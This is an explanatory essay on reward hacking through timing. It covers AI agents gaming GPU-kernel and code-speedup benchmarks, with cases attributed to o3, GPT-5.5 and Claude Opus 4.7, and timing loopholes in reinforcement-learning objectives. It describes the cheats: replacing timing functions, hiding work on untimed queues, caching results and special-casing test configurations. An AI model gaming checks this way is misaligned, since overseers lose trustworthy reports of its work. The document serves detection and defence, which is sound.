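The task was to speed up a program that trains a language model while leaving the trained model nearly unchanged. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* explains that an agent can cheat by copying an already trained model and skipping the training. The experiment therefore shows that instructions did little to stop o3 from cheating in this way, but not whether they would stop it from altering a timer.

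Misunderstanding can't explain all of this behaviour. METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. People who attempted METR's tasks could also earn money by scoring well, but METR knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did, though on rare occasions people failed to start their clock on time.

### Is the time false, or is the program really fast?

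A designer can distinguish false times from other cheats by timing the program again with a clock that the program can't access and that covers all its work. If the new time is clearly longer, the original time was false. If the two times agree, the program did finish that quickly, and the fault is elsewhere, for example in the correctness test.

NVIDIA's *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents optimise GPU kernels and rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total, for cheating.

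| What the program did | Submissions | Was the time false? |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated with less precise numbers than the task required | 259 | No |
| Replaced the timing functions | 134 | Yes |
| Ran work on a queue that the timer didn't cover | 100 | Yes |
| Stored a result during the correctness test and returned it during timing | 67 | No |
| Other cheats | 29 | Sometimes |

If no submission is counted twice, as the last row assumes, about 40% of the rejected programs had false times. Most of the others did run faster, because they did less work than the task required.

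A weak correctness test can let a kernel score a large speedup by skipping the computation. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The test inputs contained no negative numbers, so the kernel passed by returning them unchanged. Its running time was measured correctly, and it scored a 374-fold speedup.

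A speedup can also mislead when both times are correct, if the reference program is needlessly slow. KernelBench's reference didn't use the GPU's fast circuits for multiplying matrices, which a single setting turns on. After Zhang and colleagues turned them on and tested the kernels on more varied inputs, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, meaning its kernels were on average slower than the improved reference.

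Published cheating rates often combine all these problems. Shetty and Jain (2025) studied GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up real software. A solution counts if it preserves correctness and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. They had GPT-5 judge each solution several times and took a majority vote. On average, 30% of attempts were cheats, and 18% were cheats that also passed the correctness tests. For some reasoning models, such as o3, the rate of cheats that passed the tests was as high as 30%.

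The GSO cheats included storing the results of earlier calls, tuning code to the test data and deleting features. These can actually shorten the measured runs, so better timing wouldn't expose them. The 95% requirement removed many of them because crude tricks rarely matched the expert's speedup. The requirement would be less useful against a program that controls the timer and can report any speedup.

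*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) uses an even broader measure. Its agents improved code over many steps using public tests, and the researchers then checked the code on tasks the agents hadn't seen. On KernelBench, 73.8% of optimisations improved the public score without improving performance on the unseen tasks. On ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems, the figure was 46.8%. In an analysis by number of steps, the share rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

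These results suggest that longer optimisation makes a public score less reliable, but the measure also counts honest improvements that help only on the public tests. Prompting the agents to criticise their own work reduced the KernelBench rate by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. It had no consistent benefit on ALE-Bench, and in some settings the rate rose.

### Waiting for all the work

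A timer that waits for every queue to finish includes any work hidden in a second queue. It doesn't penalise programs that use several queues legitimately. If two 5-millisecond jobs run at the same time and both finish after 5 milliseconds, the timer shows 5 milliseconds.

The defence fails if the timer doesn't wait for every queue or if the program can disable the wait, as o3's program did. It also doesn't catch programs that copy an answer, because they have no unfinished work to wait for.

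NVIDIA's benchmark bans extra queues so that it doesn't have to find every one. This makes hidden work easier to reject, but it also rules out legitimate programs that save time by running jobs side by side. Lin and colleagues accept this limitation because the large AI calculations in their benchmark typically gain little from extra queues.

Another approach is to time a program with and without the wait and compare the results. Li, Song and colleagues used this check on GPU programs, but flagged a program only if it took at least three times as long with the wait. A program that takes 10 milliseconds but hides 6 of them would be timed at 4 milliseconds without the wait. That is a ratio of 2.5, so the program would pass. The check also missed a test program that the researchers had written to hide its work.

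The check found no false times in 716 records of programs and tasks, although the largest ratio was 1.75. Since the check had missed its own test case, this result doesn't rule out hidden work. A separate check for altered timing functions caught both of its test programs.

The researchers also timed the reference program against itself to see whether the measurements were stable. They withheld the speedups of 394 of 577 records because the results varied too much or the check was otherwise inconclusive. Many of those speedups may have been real. The computer was shared and its GPU ran at a varying speed, so the check would probably reject fewer real speedups on a dedicated machine.

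Very short programs create a different problem, because starting a GPU program also takes time. If starting takes 0.01 milliseconds and the calculation takes 0.003, making the calculation twice as fast only reduces the total from 0.013 to 0.0115, a speedup of 1.13. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revised version of the benchmark, therefore uses longer calculations, aiming for 1 to 15 milliseconds in its two easier levels, where some tasks had taken only about 0.01 milliseconds.

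### Timing from a separate process

An operating system normally prevents one process, or running program, from changing the memory of another. A designer can therefore keep the timer in a separate process from the agent's program. The timing process starts the timer when it sends the input and stops it when it has received the complete output. The agent's program can still replace its own timing functions, but the score doesn't depend on them.

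Running the agent's code in a separate process helps prevent faked times only if the timer is outside that process. NVIDIA's benchmark runs each submission in its own process, which stops it from affecting later submissions, but the benchmark still checks whether the submission has replaced the timing functions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar precaution for training a coding model. The model writes its code changes in one environment and the training system tests them in another, so alterations to the first environment don't directly carry over.

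A separate timer doesn't stop a program from copying an answer or returning a stored one. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Ascend AI chips, partly addresses this by giving credit for speed only if it detects the submitted kernel running on the chip. The designer also has to keep the correct answers where the program can't access them and use new inputs for the timed runs.

Even when a program doesn't cheat, its measured running time includes the time it takes to pass data between processes. Suppose passing the data takes 2 milliseconds, a new kernel takes 0.5 milliseconds, and the reference kernel takes 1 millisecond. The new kernel is twice as fast as the reference, but the measured times are 2.5 and 3 milliseconds, a speedup of only 1.2. A benchmark that requires a speedup of 1.5 would wrongly reject the new kernel. Running the calculation many times on different inputs before returning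 all the outputs reduces this error.

### Speeds beyond the hardware's limit

A designer can also check whether the hardware could have done the work in the recorded time. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an NVIDIA H100. This takes about 137 billion operations, and the chip can do at most about 990 trillion per second, so the calculation needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.03 milliseconds, but the chip can do this while it calculates, so any time below 0.138 milliseconds is suspicious.

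In the following constructed example, the designer applies this limit to three programs. The third multiplies by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on one diagonal.

| Program | Real time | Recorded time | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides nearly all its work | 0.5 ms | 0.01 ms | Caught |
| Hides some of its work | 0.5 ms | 0.2 ms | Passes |
| Uses an honest shortcut for a diagonal matrix | 0.03 ms | 0.03 ms | Wrongly flagged |

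The legitimate shortcut multiplies each row by one number instead of doing the full matrix multiplication. One CUDA-L1 program ran 64 times as fast this way. The designer could avoid flagging it by calculating the limit for the shortcut, but only if they knew the shortcut existed.

NVIDIA calculates its limits from the sizes of the inputs, not their values, so an honest program that exploits patterns in the data can also run faster than the limit. Lin and colleagues treat a time below the limit as a reason to review both the program and the limit. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) likewise uses hardware limits to screen programs before further review, since nobody can list every possible cheat in advance.

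KernelGuard combines hardware limits, fixed rules and a language model that inspects suspicious programs. When the model flags a new cheat with high confidence, the system turns the finding into a rule that takes less compute to run. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* (2026), tested it in three public competitions over 32 days. After they introduced it, the share of submissions identified as cheats fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) to 0.37% (152 of 40,998).

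This is encouraging evidence from real competitions, but it compares earlier submissions with later ones, and the participants may have changed. It also doesn't separate the effect of hardware limits from the effects of the other checks. Both percentages exclude undetected cheats.

### Tests on configurations the agent hasn't seen

Testing on held-out configurations can expose a program that runs fast only on the cases in the test, which hardware limits cannot do. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three language models improve GPU kernels over repeated rounds, scoring the kernels on a few configurations. He then tested each final kernel on a different size, setting or type of data. Of the 53 kernels that had become faster over the rounds, 16 (30%) did not keep the gain in this second test.

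In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a kernel with a special code path for the setting that all the search tests shared. The kernel ran 8.14 times as fast as the starting version on those tests, but on the held-out configuration it was slower, at 0.90 times the starting version's speed. The timer was correct for both measurements. Nobody had asked the models to cheat, but the search kept whichever kernel scored best on the search tests.

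Two of the 16 failures were genuine improvements. On the held-out configuration, the starting kernel was already close to the hardware's limit, so even a better kernel could not run much faster. Rejecting every kernel that fails to speed up would therefore discard some genuine improvements.

Another four kernels passed only because the task descriptions disclosed the held-out configurations and the models wrote special code for them. When Gallego repeated the tasks without disclosing the configurations, the models no longer did this. Keeping the configurations secret may not be enough if there are only a few possibilities, since a model can write a fast path for each one it expects and leave the others slow.

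A kernel that works well for only one size can also be what its user needs. Zhang and colleagues therefore vary the values in their hidden tests but keep the sizes the same. This catches the kernel that ignored negative numbers without penalising one tuned for a particular size.

Testing on held-out configurations does little to catch faked running times. A program that hides work from the timer by running it on another queue can do so for any size or setting, so the same faulty timer will show a large speedup on the new configurations too.

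## Limits on action duration and charges for each decision

An agent that chooses how long its actions last can drift to an extreme even when the clock is accurate. Suppose one robot decides every tenth of a second and another decides every second. The first can copy anything the second does by repeating each command ten times, and it can also react in between. If there is no penalty for each decision, deciding more often can't lower the best score an agent can reach, so the agent has no reason to choose long actions.

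In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) trained agents to learn their own options on Atari games. Without a charge for ending an option, the probability of ending it at each step rose quickly to 100%, so every option lasted a single step. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* explains that the best policy doesn't need longer options, because single-step actions can do everything longer options can. It also describes the opposite failure, in which an agent picks one option and keeps it for the whole task.

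A badly designed objective can push an agent further toward long or short actions, as bonuses and penalties per step do. Designers respond by limiting how long actions can last, penalizing each decision, or both.

### Infinitely many decisions in a finite time

An agent that waits half a second, then a quarter, then an eighth, halving the wait each time, makes infinitely many decisions before one second has passed. Engineers call this Zeno behaviour, after Zeno's paradox of a runner who must endlessly cover half the remaining distance. If the agent earned a point per decision, its score would be infinite. If it were going to hit a wall after one second, a score that adds up rewards decision by decision would never include the penalty.

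*Timed Games with Bounded Window Parity Objectives* (2022) addresses this loophole in games where two players choose how long to wait before each move. It treats staying safe by stopping time as unrealistic, so a player normally has to reach the goal while time keeps advancing. But the opponent could then avoid losing by always choosing a delay of zero. The rules therefore also give the win to a player who is not to blame when time stalls.

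Semi-Markov theory excludes Zeno behaviour through its usual condition, that every action has some chance of lasting longer than a fixed time ε. *Processing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Risk-sensitive Semi-Markov Decision Problems with Discounted Cost and General Utilities* (2021) both state it with a second constant p above zero. If F(ε | s, a) is the probability that the next decision comes within ε seconds, then for every state and action

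F(ε | s, a) ≤ 1 − p

So n decisions take at least npε seconds on average. With p = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 seconds, a million decisions take at least 1,000 seconds on average.

This assumption doesn't restrain an agent that sets its own durations. It holds automatically if the agent picks from a finite set of positive durations, but it fails if the agent may pick any positive duration, because for any ε the agent can pick a duration shorter than ε.

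The same problem arises in event-triggered control, where a controller computes a new command only when something happens, such as the system drifting too far from its last measured state. *Hybrid Event-Triggered and Impulsive Control for Time-Delay Systems* (2019) gives an example where the controller acts whenever the drift reaches 60% of the current state's size. Because the system has a delay, its state can reach zero in a finite time. As it approaches zero, the permitted drift shrinks too, and the controller acts infinitely often within ten seconds.

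A controller can avoid Zeno behaviour and still require decisions faster than a real machine can make them. Suppose successive intervals between decisions last 1 second, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so only finitely many decisions fit into any finite time. But the thousandth interval, which begins after about 7.5 seconds, lasts only a millisecond. *Observer-Based Event-Triggered Control of Infinite-Dimensional Linear Systems* (2026) proves that its controller avoids Zeno behaviour, but notes that the proof does not show how short the intervals may become. *Event-Triggered Communication and Control of Networked Systems for Multi-Agent Consensus* (2017) describes a guaranteed minimum interval as more appropriate for physical systems, because hardware runs at a limited rate.

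A minimum action duration limits timing exploits but doesn't remove them. With a minimum of 0.01 seconds, an agent that earns a point per decision can still collect 100 points a second. Some minimums apply only to the score, as when Tian and Yang counted every failed script as running for the full time limit.

A maximum duration limits how long the agent can go without observing anything. If a robot moves at 2 metres per second and may hold a command for 3 seconds, it can travel 6 metres before it responds to an obstacle. The maximum also affects learning. Biedenkapp and colleagues found that allowing longer repeats helped their agent up to a point, but beyond that point the many useless choices slightly lowered its performance.

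### Charging for decisions or capping their number

Treven, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *When to Sense and Control?*, combined minimum and maximum durations with a charge. In their framework, TaCoS, the agent picks a command and how long to hold it, and doesn't observe the system again until that time is up. It maximises

J = E[ Σₖ ( ∫ r(t) dt − c ) ]

where the integral covers the time that decision k lasts, and c is the interaction cost, a fixed charge for each decision. Because the reward is an integral, splitting an action changes only the total charge. Treven and colleagues expect that without a charge or a cap, the agent would act as often as the minimum duration allows. They offer this as an intuition about the objective, not as an experimental result.

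When the agent had to swing up a pendulum and balance it, a charge of 0.1 per decision cut the number of decisions from 200 to 24. The agent held strong pushes for a long time on the way up, then made more frequent corrections at the top. Making 176 fewer decisions saves 17.6 points in charges, so the agent could give up almost that much task reward and still score higher under this objective. In the experiments, higher charges generally lowered the task reward only slightly. In a simulated greenhouse, the agent made far fewer decisions without losing any task reward. The agent generally decided more often when the environments were made more random.

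Another version of TaCoS caps the number of decisions instead of charging for them. With only five decisions, the agent solved the pendulum task. For the same cap, it earned significantly more reward than an agent with evenly spaced decisions, especially when the cap was low. The agent has to track how many decisions it has left, and it gains nothing by using fewer than the cap allows. Treven and colleagues also require the action durations to add up to the full length of the episode, so the agent can't cut a bad episode short by using up its decisions quickly.

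Iten, Treven and colleagues (2025) combined TaCoS with a new exploration method in *Sample-Efficient and Scalable Exploration in Continuous-Time RL*. Their agent learns a model of how the system moves and receives a bonus for visiting situations where the model's predictions are uncertain. When the agent chose how long its actions lasted, it made fewer decisions than at a fixed rate and its returns were as high or higher. Those returns appear to include the charge for each decision, which puts an agent that can't decide less often at a disadvantage. In the basic form of the method, the exploration bonus builds up over time, as the reward does, so splitting an action into shorter ones doesn't increase the bonus.

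### Exploration bonuses paid per decision

Karimi and colleagues also reward exploration, but their method, CTCO, pays the bonus once per decision. The policy chooses a duration and an option, which here is a smooth curve of motor commands. The bonus is proportional to the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choice is. The researchers also subtract a fixed charge at every decision, because an agent can find solutions that work at arbitrarily high frequencies, and such frequencies make training harder. Together these give

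J = E[ Σₖ e^(−βtₖ) ( Rₖ + β_E·Hₖ − β_h ) ]

where Hₖ is the entropy at decision k, β_E is the weight on entropy and β_h is the charge. Every decision adds β_E·H − β_h to the score, whatever it achieves in the task. The bonus alone therefore pays for extra decisions whenever

H > β_h / β_E

Karimi and colleagues set the charge to 0.05 in their simulated tasks. Suppose the weight is 0.02, so the bonus equals the charge at an entropy of 2.5. The table gives the discounted total of bonus and charge over an endless task with constant entropy, using the discount from the paper's simulations, 0.98 per 0.05 seconds.

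| Entropy | Bonus minus charge, per decision | Total when deciding every 0.5 s | Total when deciding every 0.05 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.03 | −0.16 | −1.5 |

The charge discourages short actions only once the policy has become predictable enough that deciding less often raises its score. A very random policy raises its score by deciding more often.

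Random actions normally reduce an agent's task reward, but short ones largely cancel each other out. Łyskawa and Wawrzyński (2023), in *Actor-Critic with variable time discretization via sustained actions*, calculated that replacing one random action with n independent ones in the same short period divides the variance of the resulting movement by n. Ten short actions would therefore earn ten entropy bonuses while disturbing the robot less than one long action would.

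The break-even point also depends on the unit of time. Because duration is continuous, recording it in milliseconds instead of seconds raises its entropy by ln 1,000, or about 6.9. With an entropy weight of 0.02, this adds about 0.14 to the score at every decision, which is more than the charge of 0.05.

Karimi and colleagues don't report that an agent exploited the bonus, but they acknowledge that performance can be sensitive to the size of the charge. A designer could remove the incentive by multiplying the entropy by the action's duration, so that the bonus accrues per second.

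### Scoring a duration by where it ends

A method for choosing durations can also introduce a bias of its own, even without a bonus or a charge. The module that chooses the number of frames in *Adaptive Action Duration with Contextual Bandits for Deep Reinforcement Learning* is a contextual bandit, a learner that picks an option to suit the situation and considers only the immediate result. It scores a duration by the change in estimated value:

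score = max over a′ of Q(s_after, a′) − Q(s_before, a)

The starting value Q(s_before, a) is the same for every duration, so the bandit learns to choose whichever duration ends in the state with the highest value. It does not account for the reward the agent earns during the action or the time the action takes.

TempoRL, the method of Biedenkapp and colleagues, includes both. Its value for repeating action a for j steps is

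Q(s, j | a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(j−1) r_(j−1) + γʲ Q(s_j, a′) ]

where s_j is the state after the repeats and a′ is the next action. In the following constructed example, the agent twice chooses between holding an action for 2 frames and for 20, with a discount of 0.99 per frame.

| Choice | Duration | Discounted reward during the action | Value of the final state | TempoRL value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
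| First | 2 frames | 3 | 4 | **6.92** |
| First | 20 frames | 0 | **5** | 4.09 |
| Second | 2 frames | 0 | **5** | 4.90 |
| Second | 20 frames | 3 | 4 | **6.27** |

The bandit wrongly picks the long action in the first case and the short one in the second, so it doesn't always favour long actions.

The bandit favours longer actions when the reward still lies ahead. Suppose an agent is walking straight towards a goal worth 1 point that is 20 frames away. The state's value is 0.818 at the start, 0.826 after one frame and 0.904 after ten. A ten-frame action therefore scores about 0.086 and a one-frame action only 0.008, although the agent reaches the goal at the same moment either way. The bandit doesn't add up the scores of successive decisions, so it chooses the longer action. When the agent is collecting the last rewards in an area, the state's value falls, and the bandit prefers short actions.

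The published results don't show which effect was stronger in practice. The paper reports the shares of short, medium and long actions in five Atari games, but in three of the games they add up to between 104% and 110%. For the driving game Enduro, the share of long actions is 54% in the text and 45% in the table. The agent outperformed the three comparison agents in all five games, so the flawed score didn't stop it from learning to play.

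TempoRL's values don't change which policy is best, but they may not determine how long to repeat an action, because one long repeat and several short ones have the same value if they lead to the same result. On the grid with the cliff, the agent's number of decisions began to rise again after about 6,000 of its 10,000 training episodes. Biedenkapp and colleagues attribute this to different durations reaching equal values, since their program chose among tied durations at random. Choosing the longest one would keep the number of decisions low without a charge for each decision.

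### When a charge makes the agent act too rarely

A charge per decision works like the penalty per step that made the delivery robot take longer steps. It belongs in the objective if each decision uses up something the designer cares about. Treven and colleagues give the examples of a greenhouse, where someone has to inspect the crop, and medical treatment, where each decision may require an examination. In these cases, the charge should equal the cost of the inspection or examination.

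Designers also add charges to make learning easier, even when decisions cost almost nothing. Such a charge changes which policy is best. In a constructed example, a robot checks a tank for leaks. Leaks start at random moments, once every 100 minutes on average, and each loses 2 points a minute until the next check. If the robot checks every δ minutes, a leak lasts δ/2 minutes on average, so over 100 minutes the robot loses

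δ + 100c/δ

points, where c is the cost of a check. The best interval is 10√c minutes.

| Interval between checks | Lost to leaks in 100 minutes | Total loss if a check costs 0.01 | Total loss if a check costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 | **2** | 101 |
| 10 minutes | 10 | 10.1 | **20** |

If each check only reads a sensor and loses 0.01 points, the robot should check every minute. If somebody has to walk to the tank and each check loses 1 point, the robot should check every ten minutes. Now suppose each check only reads a sensor, but the designer charges 1 point for it to speed up training. The robot learns to wait ten minutes between checks, and the actual loss is 10.1 points instead of 2. This is a mixed case under the definition of a timing exploit, because waiting raises the measured score from −101 to −20 but leaves the designer worse off.

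Charging an agent only when it switches to a different action has a similar effect. In *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019), such an agent repeats its current action until the accumulated gain from switching exceeds the charge. This charge suits a machine that wears out when its commands change, but it doesn't discourage frequent observation, because an agent that observes and then repeats its action isn't charged.

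Charges can still improve training. Harb and colleagues justify theirs partly as a measure of the computation each decision takes and partly as a way to learn faster. In the Atari game Hero, one version of their agent scored 2,625 without a charge, 20,100 with a charge of 0.02 and 13,490 with 0.03. In Breakout, the same settings gave scores of 395, 430 and 363, so the 0.03 charge did worse than none. The right size also depends on the game, because a charge has less effect where rewards are large.

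Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, argue that a fixed charge may fail to stop needless switching if it is too low, and may keep the agent from adapting if it is too high. They instead base the charge for ending an option on how much better that option is than the best alternative, so the charge is zero when another option is at least as good. An agent that learned the charge by maximising its score would set it to zero, because a charge can only lower the score. They therefore use a separate training target that ties the charge to the difference in value.

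The researchers tested this on a simulated pinball task in which the goal moved after 250 episodes. Over the next ten episodes, their agent reached the new goal 52% of the time, compared with 18% for an agent with a fixed charge. The method depends on accurate value estimates, because an agent that overestimates the value of its current option also sets too high a charge for leaving it.

Karimi and colleagues trained a real robot arm to reach for a bean bag that stayed still. When somebody moved the bag too quickly, the arm could lose track of it, because the policy gets no new observation until the current option ends. The policy could choose shorter options to reduce this risk, but the charge for each decision discourages them.

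Łyskawa and Wawrzyński kept the benefit of long actions in training without changing the objective. At each step, their agent continues its current action with a set probability and otherwise chooses a new one. At first, an action lasts two, four or eight steps on average, depending on the experiment. This average falls steadily to one over the first 30,000 to 300,000 of 3 million training steps, and the finished policy chooses an action at every step. On four simulated robots, the method outperformed standard algorithms.

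A designer can phase out a charge in the same way. The designer could start training the leak-checking robot with a charge of 1 point per check, then lower it to the real cost of 0.01 well before training ends. The designer would then judge the finished policy at that cost.

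## Comparing objectives by how they respond to changes of timing

Limits and charges affect how an agent divides up its time, but the objective determines whether it gains by doing so. The following constructed example compares five objectives on the same behaviour. An agent works for 100 seconds, and the designer wants it to earn as many points as possible from finished jobs. It might behave in any of these ways:

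- Steady: the agent does ten jobs worth 10 points each, and each job is a single 10-second action.
- Split: the agent does the same ten jobs at the same times, but decides every 0.1 seconds. The points for a job arrive when it is finished.
- Crumbs: the agent does a job worth 1 point in 0.1 seconds, then idles for 9.9 seconds in one action, and repeats this ten times.
- Instant failure: the agent makes attempts that fail after 0.01 seconds and earn nothing.
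- Idle: the agent takes one 100-second action that does nothing.

| Behaviour | Decisions | Points per decision | Total with a bonus of 1 per decision | Mean of each decision's rate | Total points over total time | Total discounted by e^(−0.01t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | **10** | 110 | 1 | **1** | **60.1** |
| Split | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,100 | 1 | **1** | **60.1** |
| Crumbs | 20 | 0.5 | 30 | **5** | 0.1 | 6.6 |
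| Instant failure | 10,000 | 0 | **10,000** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Idle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The steady and split agents earn 100 points each, the crumbs agent earns 10, and the other two earn nothing. Only the last two objectives rank the behaviours in that order.

Points per decision ranks the steady agent first, but gives the split agent a hundredth of the steady agent's score for the same work. It also ranks the split agent below the crumbs agent. An agent that has to decide every 0.1 seconds while working could therefore raise its score fivefold by switching to the crumbs agent's behavior, even though it would earn 90% fewer points.

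With a bonus per decision, the agent that fails instantly scores highest because its 10,000 bonuses far outweigh the 100 points available for work. Turning the bonus into a penalty doesn't help, because the idle agent then scores −1, ahead of the crumbs agent at −10 and the split agent at −900.

The mean of each decision's rate ranks the crumbs agent first because it counts short decisions as much as long ones. It favoured the agent that alternated between quick successes and long failures for the same reason. It gives the steady and split agents equal scores only because all the split agent's decisions are equally long.

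### The harmonic mean

In *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs*, Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues (2026) argue that dividing total reward by total time can give the wrong rate when rewards and durations change over time. They propose a version of the harmonic mean, which looks better suited to rates. The harmonic mean is the number of values divided by the sum of their reciprocals. For example, a driver who covers the same distance once at 20 km/h and once at 40 km/h averages about 26.7 km/h, not 30.

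Zero has no reciprocal, so their version takes the harmonic means of the positive and the negative rates separately, counts each zero as zero, and weights each part by its number of decisions. The crumbs agent has ten rates of 10 and ten of 0, so it scores 5, while the steady agent scores 1, which is the same wrong ranking as before. An idle action counts as one zero however long it lasts, so the crumbs agent would still score 5 if it idled for an hour between jobs.

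The formula can also give the wrong average rate when the agent never idles. The driving example works because both trips cover the same distance, but jobs can be worth different amounts. If an agent earns 10 points in 10 seconds and then 1 point in 0.1 seconds, the harmonic mean of its rates is 1.82 points per second, but its actual average is 11 points in 10.1 seconds, or 1.09 points per second.

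Shtossel and colleagues prove that, for positive rewards, the harmonic mean equals total reward over total time only if reward is uncorrelated with the time taken per point of reward. Any difference is an error in the harmonic mean, because they define the objective as total reward over total time, yet they treat it as a fault in the ratio of totals. They report better results than existing algorithms on a small two-state problem and on Bitcoin trading, where reward rates fluctuate. Those results don't prevent an agent that chooses its own durations from exploiting the formula.

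A designer who wants a score to follow recent changes can let old rewards and durations fade from the two totals. They should fade at a fixed rate per second. If each decision instead reduced the weight of the past by 10%, ten decisions lasting a hundredth of a second each would reduce it by about 65% in a tenth of a second.

### What a robust objective needs

An objective that withstands changes of timing meets five conditions:

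1. Reward adds up over clock time, with each one-off reward counted once.
2. The objective either discounts exponentially in clock time or divides total reward by total time.
3. Every action takes at least some fixed minimum time.
4. Failed attempts count for the time they take.
5. The agent can't alter the clock.

*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an objective that meets the first two. It counts the reward at every underlying time step between decisions and discounts by elapsed time. The discount must be exponential because any other discount per action changes when the agent splits an action.

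Each row of the next table drops only one of the five conditions. In each row, the better behaviour actually earns more, but the worse one gets the higher score. The score is total reward divided by total time in every row except the second.

| Condition dropped | Better behaviour | Its score | Worse behaviour | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Each decision earns a bonus of 1 | Steady | 1.1 | Instant failure | 100 |
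| 2. The discount is 0.99 per decision | Split | 5.8 | Crumbs | 9.1 |
| 3. Actions can be arbitrarily short | Servicing a machine | 0.8 | Never reaching its breakdown | 0.9 |
| 4. The time spent on failures doesn't count | Steady | 1 | Gambling on a method that usually fails | 2 |
| 5. The agent can stop the clock | Steady | 1 | Crumbs, with the clock stopped while idle | 10 |

In the third row, a machine breaks down after 100 seconds unless the agent spends 20 of them servicing it. The careful agent services the machine and earns 80 points in 100 seconds. The careless agent works for 90 seconds, earns 90 points, and would lose 500 when the machine breaks. But it then waits 5 seconds and keeps halving the wait, which is called Zeno behaviour. The waits always total less than 10 seconds, so the agent never reaches the breakdown and its score approaches 90 points in 100 seconds. A real machine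 would still break down, but a simulator that advances only from one decision to the next would never reach that point.

In *A Zone-Based Algorithm for Timed Parity Games*, Geeraerts, Herbreteau and colleagues (2025) describe a similar loophole in a two-player game. Under the classical rules, one player can repeatedly reset a timer with no delay, which keeps the other from ever forcing a win.

In the fourth row, the gambling agent uses a method that takes 5 seconds and succeeds one time in ten. In 100 seconds it makes 20 attempts and earns about 20 points, so its real rate is 0.2 points per second. If the score counts only the 10 seconds spent on successful attempts, the rate appears to be 2 points per second.

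If the designer scores a whole run, it is enough to count the time each failure actually took. If training compares single decisions, a failure may need a larger penalty, such as the full time limit, which Tian and Yang used for failed scripts.

The clock in the last row counts only the ten 0.1-second intervals in which the crumbs agent works, so 10 points appear to take 1 second. No formula can correct this, because every formula uses the clock's reading.

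### Rewards with deadlines

Some tasks have explicit deadlines, which a reward function can't express if it depends only on the current state and action. A reward machine partly solves this problem by tracking which stage of the task the agent has reached and giving rewards for moving between stages.

Roy, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *About Time*, added clocks to these diagrams. In a timed reward machine, moving to the next stage can require a clock to read at most some value, such as 14, and can reset a clock. The agent chooses how long to wait before each action, and the action takes one unit of time. Discounting depends on elapsed time. Because every action takes one unit, the agent cannot make infinitely many decisions in a finite time.

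The experiments used two small grid worlds, one with a taxi and the other with a frozen lake full of holes. In one task, the taxi had to pick up a passenger after at least 12 units of time, reach a green zone within the next 15, and drop the passenger off within 15 more. An agent rewarded only for completing the whole task failed to learn it reliably. With a timed reward machine that also rewarded it for meeting each time limit along the way, the agent learned to complete the task.

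An agent that can choose its waits precisely will often act right at the edge of a time limit. Roy and colleagues give an example with a discount of 0.9 per unit of time. The agent earns 5 points for one move and 7 for the next, and loses 1 point per unit of waiting. The wait before the first move must be longer than 0 and shorter than 1, or the agent loses 10 points on one of the moves instead of earning any. It scores 11.13 if it waits 0.1 units and 11.28 if it waits 0.01. It can always do slightly better by waiting less, but it never reaches 11.3, so no best policy exists. If the wait had to be at least 0.01 units, there would be a best policy.

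The paper uses this tendency to speed up learning by considering only waits close to whole numbers, where the limits lie. The tendency also means that designers have to include any safety margin in the limit itself. If a car has to slow down for 3 seconds to let a pedestrian cross, the agent will probably slow down for 3 seconds and no longer.

The formula for the discounted total can also be exploited, because it discounts a reward for the time before the decision that earns it, but not for the time that decision takes. Suppose an agent has to let nine units of time pass before it can collect 10 points, and waiting carries no penalty. If the agent waits and then acts as part of a single decision, the reward counts as 10. If it first takes nine separate actions that do nothing, the reward counts as 3.9. Discounting the reward according to when it arrives fixes this.

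The other loophole is that the formula penalises the time an agent chooses to wait but not the unit of time that an action takes. If the penalty is 1 point per unit, a taxi that waits three units loses 2.71 points after discounting. A taxi that drives into a wall three times stays in the same place for just as long but loses nothing, unless the designer penalises those actions separately. Applying the waiting penalty to all the time between decisions removes the incentive to do this. Both loopholes follow from the formula, and the paper does not report an agent using either.

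A reward for each slow step can also lead an agent to take detours. Suppose a taxi earns 1 point for every step that takes at least two units of time, and must pick up its passenger by time 14. The taxi has time for seven slow steps, so if the shortest route takes only four, it can earn 3 extra points by taking a detour.

### Deadlines that count observations

Signal temporal logic is a notation for specifying how measured quantities, such as a cart's position, must behave over time. Bozkurt and colleagues turned its formulas into reward machines that start a timer each time a deadline begins to run. They tested these machines on five simulated tasks with a cart, robot arms and a robot hand. In each task, the agent had to visit a target region on one side and then one on the other, return to the centre within 30 steps of being in either region, and never leave a safe range.

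With these reward machines, the agents learned to meet the full requirement in all or nearly all test runs. The comparison agents had either a record of past observations or a network with memory, and their reward was based on how well they were meeting the formula. They did much worse once the task included the 30-step deadline. This is good evidence that explicit timers help an agent learn deadlines, but the agents could not choose how long their steps lasted. If they could, four weaknesses would matter.

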